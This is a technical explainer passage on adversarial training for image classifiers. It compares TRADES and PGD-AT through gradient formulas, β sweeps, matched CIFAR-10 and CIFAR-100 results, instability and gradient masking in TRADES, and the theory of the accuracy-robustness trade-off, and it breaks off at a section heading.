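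These comparisons of absolute size depend on the scale of the loss. In plain gradient descent, doubling a loss has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, so the ratio of the pushes on two images under the same loss is more informative. Raising β doesn't change this ratio, because it multiplies the KL push on every image equally. In the example above, the confident image gets about 18 times the push of the already misclassified one, however large β is.

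### The KL term on the clean image

The released TRADES code also lets the gradient flow through the clean prediction. Raising the labelled logit of the clean image by a small amount raises p at a rate of p(1 − p) and lowers every other probability P_k at a rate of pP_k. Applying these rates to the KL formula gives the gradient

$$p\left[\ln\frac{p}{q} - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\right].$$

In *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, Luong, Tran and Chen (2026) prove an equivalent formula for a student model that learns from a teacher. The student corresponds to the clean prediction and the teacher to the perturbed one.

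The formula is easier to read with two classes. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, use the standard logistic model, in which the probability depends on a single score. For two softmax logits, this score is the labelled logit minus the other one, and it equals the log-odds,

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Let Δ be the amount by which the attack lowers the log-odds, i.e. logit(p) − logit(q). The gradient of the KL term on the clean logit, including β, then becomes

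$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

It is positive whenever q is below p. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the KL term then lowers the clean confidence in the correct class. The cross-entropy term pushes the other way by 1 − p, which makes the net upward push on the clean logit

$$(1-p)(1-\beta p\Delta).$$

The two terms cancel when Δ = 1/(βp). For β = 6, this is a drop in log-odds of 0.18 at p = 0.95, 0.33 at p = 0.50 and 1.67 at p = 0.10. The lower p is, the more the attack must reduce the log-odds before the KL term outweighs the cross-entropy term.

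This pull on the clean logit has no upper limit, unlike the push on the perturbed one. If p = 0.10 and the attack lowers q to 0.001, the KL term pulls the clean logit down by 2.54 and pushes the perturbed one up by 0.59. Luong and colleagues note the same difference in their setting, where one gradient stays between −1 and 1 and the other contains a logarithm that can grow without limit.

More than two classes require a correction. Let P̂ and Q̂ be the clean and perturbed predictions over the incorrect classes only, rescaled to add up to 1. The gradient on the clean logit is then

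$$\beta\,p(1-p)\left[\Delta - \mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,\hat Q)\right].$$

The correction always pushes the clean logit up. Luong and colleagues blame it for overconfidence in language models trained this way, because it keeps raising the student's confidence even after the student matches the teacher on the labelled class. In TRADES, it works against the downward pull. Suppose the first class is correct and an attack changes the prediction from (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) to (0.10, 0.10, 0.80). The correct class keeps the same probability, so Δ is zero, but the KL term pushes the clean logit up by 0.87 at β = 6. So the rule that the KL term lowers clean confidence whenever q is below p is exact only for two classes. With more classes, the KL term lowers clean confidence only if the drop in log-odds exceeds the disagreement among the incorrect classes.

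### Three cases with β = 6

The table applies the two-class formulas to an image the network classifies confidently, one it puts at even odds, and one it already misclassifies. A plus sign means training pushes the logit of the labelled class up, and a minus sign means training pushes that logit down.

| Push on the labelled logit | p = 0.95, q = 0.60 | p = 0.50, q = 0.15 | p = 0.10, q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
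| PGD-AT, perturbed image | +0.40 | +0.85 | +0.98 |
| TRADES, KL term, perturbed image | +2.10 | +2.10 | +0.48 |
| TRADES, cross-entropy, clean image | +0.05 | +0.50 | +0.90 |
| TRADES, KL term, clean image | −0.72 | −2.60 | −0.92 |
| TRADES, total, clean image | −0.67 | −2.10 | −0.02 |

PGD-AT pushes the third image about two and a half times as hard as the first. On the perturbed image, the KL term instead pushes the third less than a quarter as hard as the first. The KL push is the same for the first two images because the attack lowers the probability by 0.35 in both, even though the first prediction stays correct and the second goes from a tie to a wrong answer.

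On the clean image, the KL term outweighs the label in the first two cases. This is one way TRADES lowers clean confidence to increase agreement. In the third case, the log-odds are −2.20 before the attack and −3.89 after it, so Δ is 1.69, just above the break-even value of 1.67. The label pushes the clean logit up by 0.90 and the KL term pulls it down by 0.92, so they nearly cancel. The three-class example in the previous section had the same p and q, with a perturbed prediction of 0.02, 0.93 and 0.05. There, the correction for the incorrect classes reduces the pull to 0.90, so the two terms cancel even more closely.

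The cross-entropy version of the disagreement term, which the TRADES paper uses in its formula, would pull the third image's clean logit down harder. The push on the perturbed logit is unchanged, but the downward pull on the clean logit becomes −βp(1 − p) logit(q). For the third image this is 2.10, far more than the label's upward push of 0.90, so training would lower the network's confidence in the correct class even on the clean image. For the first image, where q is above one half, the same term pushes the clean logit up by 0.12.

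Swapping the two predictions, which the paper permits, also changes the weighting. The push on the perturbed logit becomes βq(1 − q)Δ, and the pull on the clean logit becomes β(p − q). In the third case, the push is 0.20 and the pull is 0.48. The clean logit would then rise by a net 0.42, but the push towards robustness would be less than half its previous size.

### Small perturbations

The three cases involve large drops in probability. For a small perturbation, a simpler formula describes the KL term. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) links the TRADES penalty to the Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast the predicted distribution changes with the input. The penalty therefore limits the network's sensitivity across all classes, not just the change in one label's score.

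With two classes, and with the log-odds as the quantity that changes, the matrix reduces to the single number p(1 − p). The derivation is short:

1. The gradient of KL(P‖Q) with respect to the perturbed log-odds is q − p, which is zero before the attack.
2. The slope of the logistic curve at p is p(1 − p), so a small drop of Δ in the log-odds lowers the probability by about p(1 − p)Δ.
3. Adding up this gap as the drop grows from 0 to Δ gives

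$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\Delta^2.$$

At p = 0.5 and Δ = 0.2, the formula gives 0.00500 and the exact divergence is 0.00499. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. An attack that lowers the log-odds by the same amount on every image therefore produces the largest KL penalty on images with p near 0.5. The next table shows the pushes on the perturbed logit for a log-odds drop of 0.2, with β = 6.

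| p | q | PGD-AT | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.940 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.988 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two losses push almost equally hard on images with a high p and differ most on those with a low p. At p = 0.02, PGD-AT pushes about 46 times as hard as the other loss. The KL term also pulls the clean logit down about as much as it pushes the perturbed one up, since both amounts are close to βp(1 − p)Δ when Δ is small.

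The approximation is poor for large perturbations. In the three earlier cases it gives divergences of 0.15, 0.38 and 0.13, while the exact values are 0.33, 0.34 and 0.08, so it underestimates the penalty on the confident image and overestimates it on the misclassified one. A stronger attack also shifts the KL term's weight towards images that the network classifies confidently when clean, and further away from those with a low p. When the attack lowers the log-odds by Δ, the push on the perturbed logit is largest for images whose clean log-odds are Δ/2, which corresponds to p = 0.73 for a drop of 2 and p = 0.88 for a drop of 4.

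### What TRADES does with low-confidence images

For an image with p = 0.02, the cross-entropy term pushes the clean logit up by 0.98, while the KL term can push the perturbed logit up by at most 0.12 at β = 6. The KL term would outweigh the cross-entropy term on the clean logit only if the attack lowered the log-odds by more than 8.3, to a q of about 0.000005. TRADES therefore trains on such images mainly through its clean term and puts little pressure on the network to classify their perturbed versions correctly. PGD-AT applies almost its full push to the perturbed version straight away.

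The KL term's maximum push rises as the network learns. If the clean term raises p to 0.50, the KL term can push the perturbed logit by up to 3.00. TRADES can therefore teach an image in two stages, first the correct label and then robustness. An image whose p stays low never reaches the second stage. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) note in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* that MART, a later method, focuses more on misclassified examples than TRADES does.

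The start of training fits this account, since p is then roughly 0.1 for every image and an attack changes the prediction little. With p = 0.10 and q = 0.09, the cross-entropy push on the clean logit is 0.90, while the KL term pushes each of the two logits by only about 0.06. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) measured gradient magnitudes and found that the clean cross-entropy dominates the TRADES gradient in the first epochs. This supports the formulas for early training, when nearly every image is low-confidence, but doesn't test whether cross-entropy also dominates for the few low-confidence images that remain late in training.

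### The attack may not lower q

The comparisons so far assume that both methods train on the same perturbed image. But when the clean prediction is wrong, the TRADES attack may raise q, as in the three-class example in the previous section.

If the attack can move the log-odds by 1.69 in either direction in the third case (two classes, p = 0.10), it can lower q to 0.02, for a divergence of 0.08, or raise it to 0.38, for a divergence of 0.20. The TRADES attack therefore moves up, towards the correct class. The KL term then pushes the perturbed logit down by 1.66, against the label, and the clean logit up by 0.92.

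If an attack can move the log-odds by the same amount in either direction, moving them towards even odds always gives the larger divergence. For a misclassified image, this means moving towards the label. A deep network may allow a larger move in one direction than the other, so the third case in the table can still occur under TRADES, but it is a somewhat favourable assumption about how TRADES treats such images.

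*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) generates its training images by maximising the sum of the cross-entropy with the label and the KL divergence from the clean prediction. In this example the sum is 4.00 if q moves down and 1.17 if it moves up, so the combined attack would lower q, as PGD-AT does.

### From logits to weights

Training updates the model's weights, and the gradient for each weight is the sum, over all logits, of the gradient on the logit times how strongly that logit responds to the weight. If the labelled logit of a confident image responds three times as strongly as that of a low-confidence one, a gradient of magnitude 0.40 on the first moves the weight more than one of 0.98 on the second.

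The simplest case is logistic regression, where the score is w·x + b for weights w, input x and a constant bias b. Lee and colleagues show that the size of the cross-entropy gradient is the push multiplied by the length of the input, (1 − p)‖x‖. They assume that all inputs have nearly the same length, so the push alone determines which example has the larger gradient. They conclude that an attack widens the difference in gradient between hard and easy examples, and that this effect grows with the example's difficulty and the attack budget. Their result is for cross-entropy in a linear model, and a deep network has no such simple relation between the push and the weight gradient.

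The clean and perturbed images also share every weight, so pushes on their two logits can reinforce or cancel each other. In the linear model, with x + δ for the perturbed image, the steps that the two losses take on the weights w are proportional to

| Loss | Along the clean image x | Along the perturbation δ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 1 − q | 1 − q |
| TRADES | (1 − p)(1 − βpΔ) + β(p − q) | β(p − q) |

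In the third case, PGD-AT has a coefficient of 0.98 along both the clean image and the perturbation, while TRADES has 0.46 along the clean image and 0.48 along the perturbation. The network therefore still learns from this image under TRADES, even though the pushes on the clean logit nearly cancel, because the push on the perturbed logit also raises the clean score. In the second case, by contrast, the pushes of −2.10 and +2.10 cancel along the clean image, and almost the whole update goes into reducing the response to the perturbation.

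In a deep network, the weight gradients of the clean and adversarial losses may even oppose each other. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) measures the angle between them and combines it with their sizes in a single score. The logit formulas do not determine this angle, which depends on the network and the image.

The labelled logit is also only one of ten on CIFAR-10. In the example where an attack changes 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 to 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, the KL term does not push the labelled logit of the perturbed image, because p and q are both 0.10 there. But it pushes the second logit up by 4.20 and the third down by 4.20. So even when the push on the labelled logit is small, the loss can produce a large update that restores the network's original wrong answer.

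### Stopping the gradient at the clean prediction

*$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) splits the gradient of the TRADES disagreement term with respect to the model's weights into two parts, one for each prediction, and computes each part with the other prediction held fixed. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* expresses the same asymmetry between the two predictions as a sum of two losses, a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy.

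Detaching the clean prediction removes the part of the KL gradient that moves it. The pushes on the clean logit then become +0.05, +0.50 and +0.90 in the three cases, while the pushes on the perturbed logit stay the same. The image at even odds changes most, from −2.10 to +0.50. For the low-confidence image, the label now has its full effect on the clean logit, but the push on the perturbed logit still cannot exceed βp.

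*Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) stops the gradient in this way when it derives a penalty on the curvature of the TRADES loss, because doing so made training more stable. Keeping the gradient would have added another term to the penalty.

Waseda and colleagues tested the effect of the two parts of the gradient on a related loss, which combined cross-entropy on clean and perturbed images with a penalty on the distance between the network's internal representations of the two. With the full gradient, more than 40% of the weights received opposing gradients from the classification loss and the distance penalty. Using only the part that moves the clean representation towards the perturbed one also produced strong conflict between the gradients, while using only the other part reduced it.

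Reducing the conflict did not always improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, stopping the gradient lowered clean accuracy from 82.93% to 82.47% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.50% to 45.21%. With separate batch normalisation for clean and perturbed images, the same change raised clean accuracy from 84.35% to 85.51% and robust accuracy from 47.96% to 49.30%. On CIFAR-100, also with separate normalisation, it raised clean accuracy from 62.41% to 67.04% but lowered robust accuracy slightly, from 22.45% to 22.25%. The penalty was a distance between representations, not a KL divergence, so these figures don't show how much TRADES itself would gain from the change.

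## How much clean accuracy does each loss give up for robustness?

PGD-AT and TRADES both lower clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* reports 95.29% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinarily trained WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers. Networks of this type trained with either adversarial loss usually reach between 84% and 89%. The size of the drop depends on β in TRADES, when training stops, and settings unrelated to the loss. In the most closely matched comparison, TRADES had one to two percentage points less clean accuracy than PGD-AT and between 0.3 and 1.9 points more robust accuracy.

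### The price of a higher β

The TRADES paper reports results for a smaller network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β. The perturbation budget was 0.031, just under 8/255, and the test attack was PGD with twenty steps. The last column of the table is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, which equals the boundary error from the earlier decomposition, as far as PGD can measure it.

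| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Boundary error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 51.85 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 34.15 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 32.65 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

As β increases, robust accuracy rises by less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, a gain of about four points for each point lost. From 1 to 5, clean accuracy falls by 5.3 points and robust accuracy rises by 6.0. In the last step, from 4 to 5, clean accuracy falls by 1.18 points and robust accuracy rises by 0.39, which is hardly more than the reported spread of 0.33 in the final robust accuracy. Boundary error still falls by 1.57 points in that step, but the rise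 in natural error cancels three quarters of the improvement.

The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the task. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%. The paper suggests this is because MNIST is easier.

### The original comparison with PGD-AT

The TRADES paper (2019) then compared its method with the PGD-AT network of Mądry and colleagues, also under a twenty-step PGD attack. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on two of the three networks.

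| Network | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.30 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64 | 49.14 | no score |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 53.08 |

At β = 1, TRADES was ahead on both clean and robust accuracy. At β = 6, its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower and its robust accuracy 9.6 points higher, which looks like a very good trade-off.

The result held up under stronger attacks, so a weak test attack doesn't explain it. Increasing the attack on the β = 6 network from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered its robust accuracy only to 56.43%. AutoAttack lowered each network's robust accuracy by about three points and left a gap of 9.0 points between them. TRADES also did better against perturbations transferred from a different network. In the TRADES paper's test with an ordinary network as the source, it kept 87.60% accuracy, compared with 84.39%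 for PGD-AT. The TRADES network was more robust than this PGD-AT network, but the two differed in more than their loss.

### Early stopping

One difference was the length of training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* lists the settings of both methods. Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) and kept the final network. The TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76, close to where robust accuracy peaks before robust overfitting sets in.

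Rice and colleagues tested how much this matters by running both methods past the peak. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD.

| Method | Best checkpoint (%) | End of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| TRADES, their reproduction | 55.9 | 49.4 |

The two methods are within a point of each other when both are stopped early or both are fully trained. But TRADES appears to lead by 7.3 points if an early-stopped TRADES network is compared with a fully trained PGD-AT network. Most of the original gap comes from this difference in stopping point. Rice and colleagues selected both best checkpoints by test-set performance, so both figures in the middle column are somewhat optimistic.

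The AutoAttack results support the same conclusion. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, the early-stopped PGD-AT network had 85.34% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy, both slightly higher than the β = 6 TRADES network's. However, *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* lists this PGD-AT network as a WRN-34-20, twice as wide as the TRADES network. PGD-AT also had the advantage of stronger weight decay, 5 × 10⁻⁴ in Rice and colleagues' code against 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the TRADES code. Early stopping therefore explains most of the gap, but this comparison can't show that the two losses are equally good.

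### Matched settings

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* retrained both methods with the same settings. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and batch normalisation using its stored averages during the attack.

| Network | Loss | Clean (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 83.48 | 53.64 | 48.75 |
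| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.45 | 53.51 | 49.06 |
| WRN-34-10 | PGD-AT | 87.38 | 56.04 | 51.93 |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 85.48 | 57.45 | 53.80 |
| WRN-34-20 | PGD-AT | 87.62 | 57.04 | 53.14 |
| WRN-34-20 | TRADES | 86.43 | 57.91 | 54.39 |

On the WRN-34-10, TRADES leads by 1.9 points under AutoAttack, about a fifth of its 9.0-point lead in the original comparison, which used the same architecture. Its clean accuracy is 1.9 points lower. On the ResNet-18, it loses 2.0 points of clean accuracy and gains only 0.3 under AutoAttack. Five TRADES runs on the WRN-34-10 with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.10 points under AutoAttack, so the lead there is unlikely to be chance, but the lead on the ResNet-18 is too small to be sure of.

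Weight decay affected robustness more than the choice of loss did. Raising it from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ lifted the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD-AT on the WRN-34-10 from 48.72% to 52.19%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. PGD-AT with the higher value also beat TRADES with its original weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which reached at most 51.54%. Comparing the methods at their own published settings can therefore reverse their ranking.

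Label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 1 and spreads the rest over the other classes, closes part of the remaining gap. With a smoothing value of 0.2, PGD-AT on the WRN-34-10 reached 86.09% clean and 53.00% AutoAttack accuracy. Without smoothing it reached 86.07% and 52.19%, while TRADES reached 84.04% and 53.83% on the same architecture. (These three runs used the statistics of the current batch during the attack, so they differ slightly from the table.) Smoothing thus about halved the lead of TRADES in AutoAttack accuracy without reducing clean accuracy. The KL term also gives the perturbed prediction a soft target, so part of the benefit of TRADES may come from avoiding a target of exactly 1. The experiment doesn't test this directly, and label smoothing can itself mask gradients, according to the paper.

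PGD-AT can also trade robustness for clean accuracy without any change to the loss. In one experiment, the training attack stopped soon after it fooled the network, so training used weaker perturbations. On the WRN-34-10, this raised clean accuracy from 86.07% to 88.81% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 52.19% to 49.81%. Accuracy under PGD, a weaker test, fell by only 0.2 points, so testing with PGD alone would have missed most of the drop in robustness.

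This exchange loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained. Replacing TRADES with PGD-AT under the same settings raises clean accuracy by 2.0 points and lowers robust accuracy by 1.6, or 0.81 for each point gained. The rates are so close that TRADES at its usual β may mostly be a different point on the same trade-off rather than a better one. Testing this would require a sweep of β under matched settings, to see whether TRADES can match PGD-AT's clean accuracy with higher robust accuracy. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* varied the other settings but not β.

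### When TRADES overstates its robustness

The figures above depend on AutoAttack, and for TRADES the choice of test can matter a great deal. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* trained ResNet-18 networks repeatedly with the same settings and different random seeds. Most of its runs used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with β = 3, batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1. Two such runs gave very different results:

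| Run | Clean (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) | Square Attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The unstable network is only half as robust as the stable one, but it scores higher on clean images and under PGD, so a developer who picks the best run by these measures would choose it. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers its accuracy much more than PGD does, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. A run counts as unstable in the study if its accuracy is at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack.

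A low β was the most reliable trigger of instability. The next table shows how many of ten CIFAR-100 runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.1.

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With batches of 128, reducing the learning rate to 0.01 prevented the problem in all ten runs at β = 3 but made no difference at β = 1. The number of classes also mattered. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none were at β = 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, two of three runs were unstable at β = 1, all three at β = 3 and none at β = 6.

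These runs kept the learning rate constant, unlike normal practice. When the study cut it at epochs 100 and 150, the problem disappeared at β = 3 but not at β = 1. The results, averaged over three CIFAR-100 runs each, show how badly PGD can misrepresent the effect of β:

| β | Clean (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.73 | 28.80 | 4.82 |
| 3 | 58.60 | 28.49 | 22.86 |
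| 6 | 55.72 | 29.40 | 24.40 |

When robustness is measured with PGD, β = 1 seems to give seven more points of clean accuracy than β = 6 with almost no loss of robustness, but AutoAttack shows that nearly all of the robustness is lost. The original β sweep also used only PGD. Its general pattern is probably sound because it used CIFAR-10, where instability was rare, but its robust accuracies at β = 1 and below are the least certain.

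#### The proposed cause

The study attributes this to the KL term having no fixed label on either side of the comparison. The network can then learn to defeat this particular attack instead of becoming robust. The loss around an image becomes so rugged that the gradient at one point is a poor guide to where the loss is high a few steps away.

To detect this, the study uses a measure of whether an attack has finished its job, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For a clean image x, a perturbed image x′ and the gradient g of the attack's loss at x′,

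$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x') = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x'-x,\; g\rangle,$$

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. The first term is the largest increase that the gradient promises for any perturbation within the budget. The second is what the actual perturbation achieves. For a single pixel with a budget of 8 and a loss that rises by 0.01 per unit, FOSC is zero if the attack has moved the pixel up by 8. If the attack has ended at −8 instead, FOSC is 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. A high value means that the attack stopped in the wrong place.

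In the study's most closely examined unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102, but accuracy under PGD changed little. In several batches of that epoch, the gradient of the KL term spiked and the total gradient abruptly changed direction, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed relatively steady. This links the instability to the KL term, although a trace of one run isn't enough to establish what caused it.

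The gap between clean and perturbed accuracy on the training images also collapsed as FOSC rose, and in some epochs the network classified the perturbed images better than the clean ones. According to the study, this is a sign that the network had overfitted to the attack used in training. The TRADES attack also tends to push misclassified images towards their correct label, which may contribute, but the study doesn't report results for those images separately.

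#### The remedy

Some unstable runs recovered without help. In these, FOSC fell back to almost zero in an epoch where clean training accuracy dipped slightly, and the study suspects that a difficult batch had caused a large weight update which carried the network out of the rugged region. The proposed remedy imitates this:

1. Compute FOSC on validation images after every epoch.
2. If it exceeds a threshold, reject that epoch's network as a candidate for the final one.
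3. Add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch.

This raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.92% to 19.99% for the seeds that had produced unstable networks, about the same as in regular runs (20.09%). Clean accuracy fell from 54.24% to 52.90%, slightly below the 53.42% in regular runs. Adversarial weight perturbation, an existing method that also perturbs the network's weights during training, did not solve the problem.

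*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* concludes that researchers should not fully trust plain TRADES as a baseline with more than two classes. The risk of overestimated robustness is small for the CIFAR-10 comparisons above. On the public β = 6 network, Croce and Hein measured 59.43% accuracy under Square Attack and 55.28% under their gradient attack on cross-entropy, so the gradient attack was stronger, as it should be. The matched comparison also used AutoAttack throughout. The warning applies much more to papers that use TRADES with a low β on CIFAR-100 and report only PGD.

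### Is the trade-off inherent?

Tsipras and colleagues give a less artificial construction than the alternating strips, one in which the attack doesn't change an input's true class. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability, and two sorts of feature:

- One strong feature equals the label with a probability of, say, 0.95, and has the opposite sign otherwise.
- Many weak features each equal a tiny multiple η of the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

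Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average has a mean of ±0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is correct about 99.9% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03, and the same classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is correct 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

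No classifier can have the best of both. With p for the reliability of the strong feature, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error of at most δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For p = 0.95 this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit arises because the attack makes the weak features of a positive example look like those of a negative one. If the positive example's strong feature is right, the whole input then looks like an unattacked negative example whose strong feature is wrong, and the classifier has to give both the same answer. The first case covers 95% of positive examples and the second covers 5% of negative ones, so each percentage point of clean error on the second allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy on the first.

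This bound depends on the data distribution, so more training data cannot remove it. It would apply to photographs if accurate classification depended on many faint patterns that an attacker can reverse. Raghunathan and colleagues instead assume that a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists, and show that adversarial training can still raise clean error when data are limited.

A linear regression example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose the true weights of two features are 0 and 2, the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and variances of 10 and 1, and the clean training data contain no information about either weight. The usual method picks the smallest weights that fit the data, here 0 and 0. Its expected squared error is 10 × 0² + 1 × 2² = 4. Now add one training point where both features equal 1, with its correct value of 2. The smallest weights that fit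 it are 1 and 1, and the error rises to 10 × 1² + 1 × 1² = 11. The error rises even though the new point is correct, because the method now gives weight to the first feature, which has high variance and a true weight of 0.

Unlabelled data correct this by showing how much each feature varies. Robust self-training finds weights that fit the added point while staying close to the original model's predictions on the unlabelled inputs. In the example, it minimises 10a² + b² subject to a + b = 2, which gives a = 0.18 and b = 1.82. The error is 0.36, lower than before the point was added. Linear regression is far simpler than a deep network, but the example shows that a loss of clean accuracy doesn't have to mean that accuracy and robustness conflict.

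Results on CIFAR-10 also indicate that the amount of training data matters. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, a network that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra unlabelled images had 89.69% clean and 59.53% AutoAttack accuracy. These are 4.8 and 6.5 points higher than for the original TRADES network, although the two networks differ in more than their data. Rice and colleagues found that semi-supervised training, which adds unlabelled images, was the only remedy for robust overfitting that could beat early stopping alone, though its test results varied widely from one epoch to the next. At least part of the usual drop in clean accuracy therefore comes from a shortage of data. Nobody knows how much of the drop would remain with unlimited data, but the construction of Tsipras and colleagues shows that some of it could.

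### RobustBench and recent baselines

Progress in adversarial training since 2019 has raised both clean and robust accuracy, whereas changing β raises one only by lowering the other. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary networks with 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Of the 186, 98 are in the main CIFAR-10 track, which has a budget of 8/255, and were published between 2018 and 2024. They average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy, close to the matched results for PGD-AT and TRADES above. The most robust, a very large network called MeanSparse WRN-94-16, reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, which are 8.7 and 22.2 points higher than the original TRADES network's.

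The RobustBench ranking cannot be used to determine which loss is better. Bunzel lists architecture, publication and use of additional training data among the details it records for each network, but not the loss function. A large network trained with extra data can rank above a small one for reasons unrelated to its loss, just as weight decay could matter more than the choice between PGD-AT and TRADES.

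Even the best entries have lower clean accuracy than ordinary classifiers. MeanSparse is 5.9 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which reaches 99.5%. That classifier has a different architecture, so Bunzel also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related design. In that comparison, the average gap on the main track was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with a non-robust one, has the smallest gap to the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, at 4.3 points.

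Two robust networks in the other tracks had higher clean accuracy than their matched baselines, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget and by 0.39 on ImageNet. This is weak evidence that a network can become robust without losing clean accuracy, because the CIFAR-10 baseline was for a related but different architecture and the ImageNet baselines came from the original training recipes instead of later, improved ones.

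Newer papers still use TRADES as a baseline, often in a much better-tuned form. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) takes its version from a 2020 study of training settings by Gowal and colleagues. Without extra data, a WRN-28-10 trained this way averaged 84.33% clean and 55.19% AutoAttack accuracy over three runs. Its robust accuracy is 1.4 points higher than that of the WRN-34-10 in the matched comparison, which has more layers, but its clean accuracy is 1.2 points lower. The paper's new loss beat this baseline on CIFAR-10 with all three networks tested. On CIFAR-100, with the largest network, it improved clean accuracy by 2.54 points and robust accuracy by 1.12, so changing the loss can still improve on a well-tuned TRADES network.

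TRADES can have higher clean accuracy than PGD-AT, the other standard method. In the *PRBench* benchmark (2025), a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-100 with TRADES was about one point more accurate on clean images than one trained with PGD-AT, and roughly two to four points more accurate under attack. The two-point deficit in clean accuracy that TRADES has on CIFAR-10 therefore may not hold for other data sets and training recipes.

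## Does it help to give low-confidence examples more weight?

TRADES does little to train a network to classify perturbed versions of low-confidence images correctly. Several later methods give more weight in the training loss to these images, or to others that are easy to attack. These methods usually raise accuracy under PGD. Under AutoAttack the gain is mostly small or absent, and one method, GAIRAT, scores 8 to 16 percentage points below plain PGD-AT.

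### The experiment behind MART

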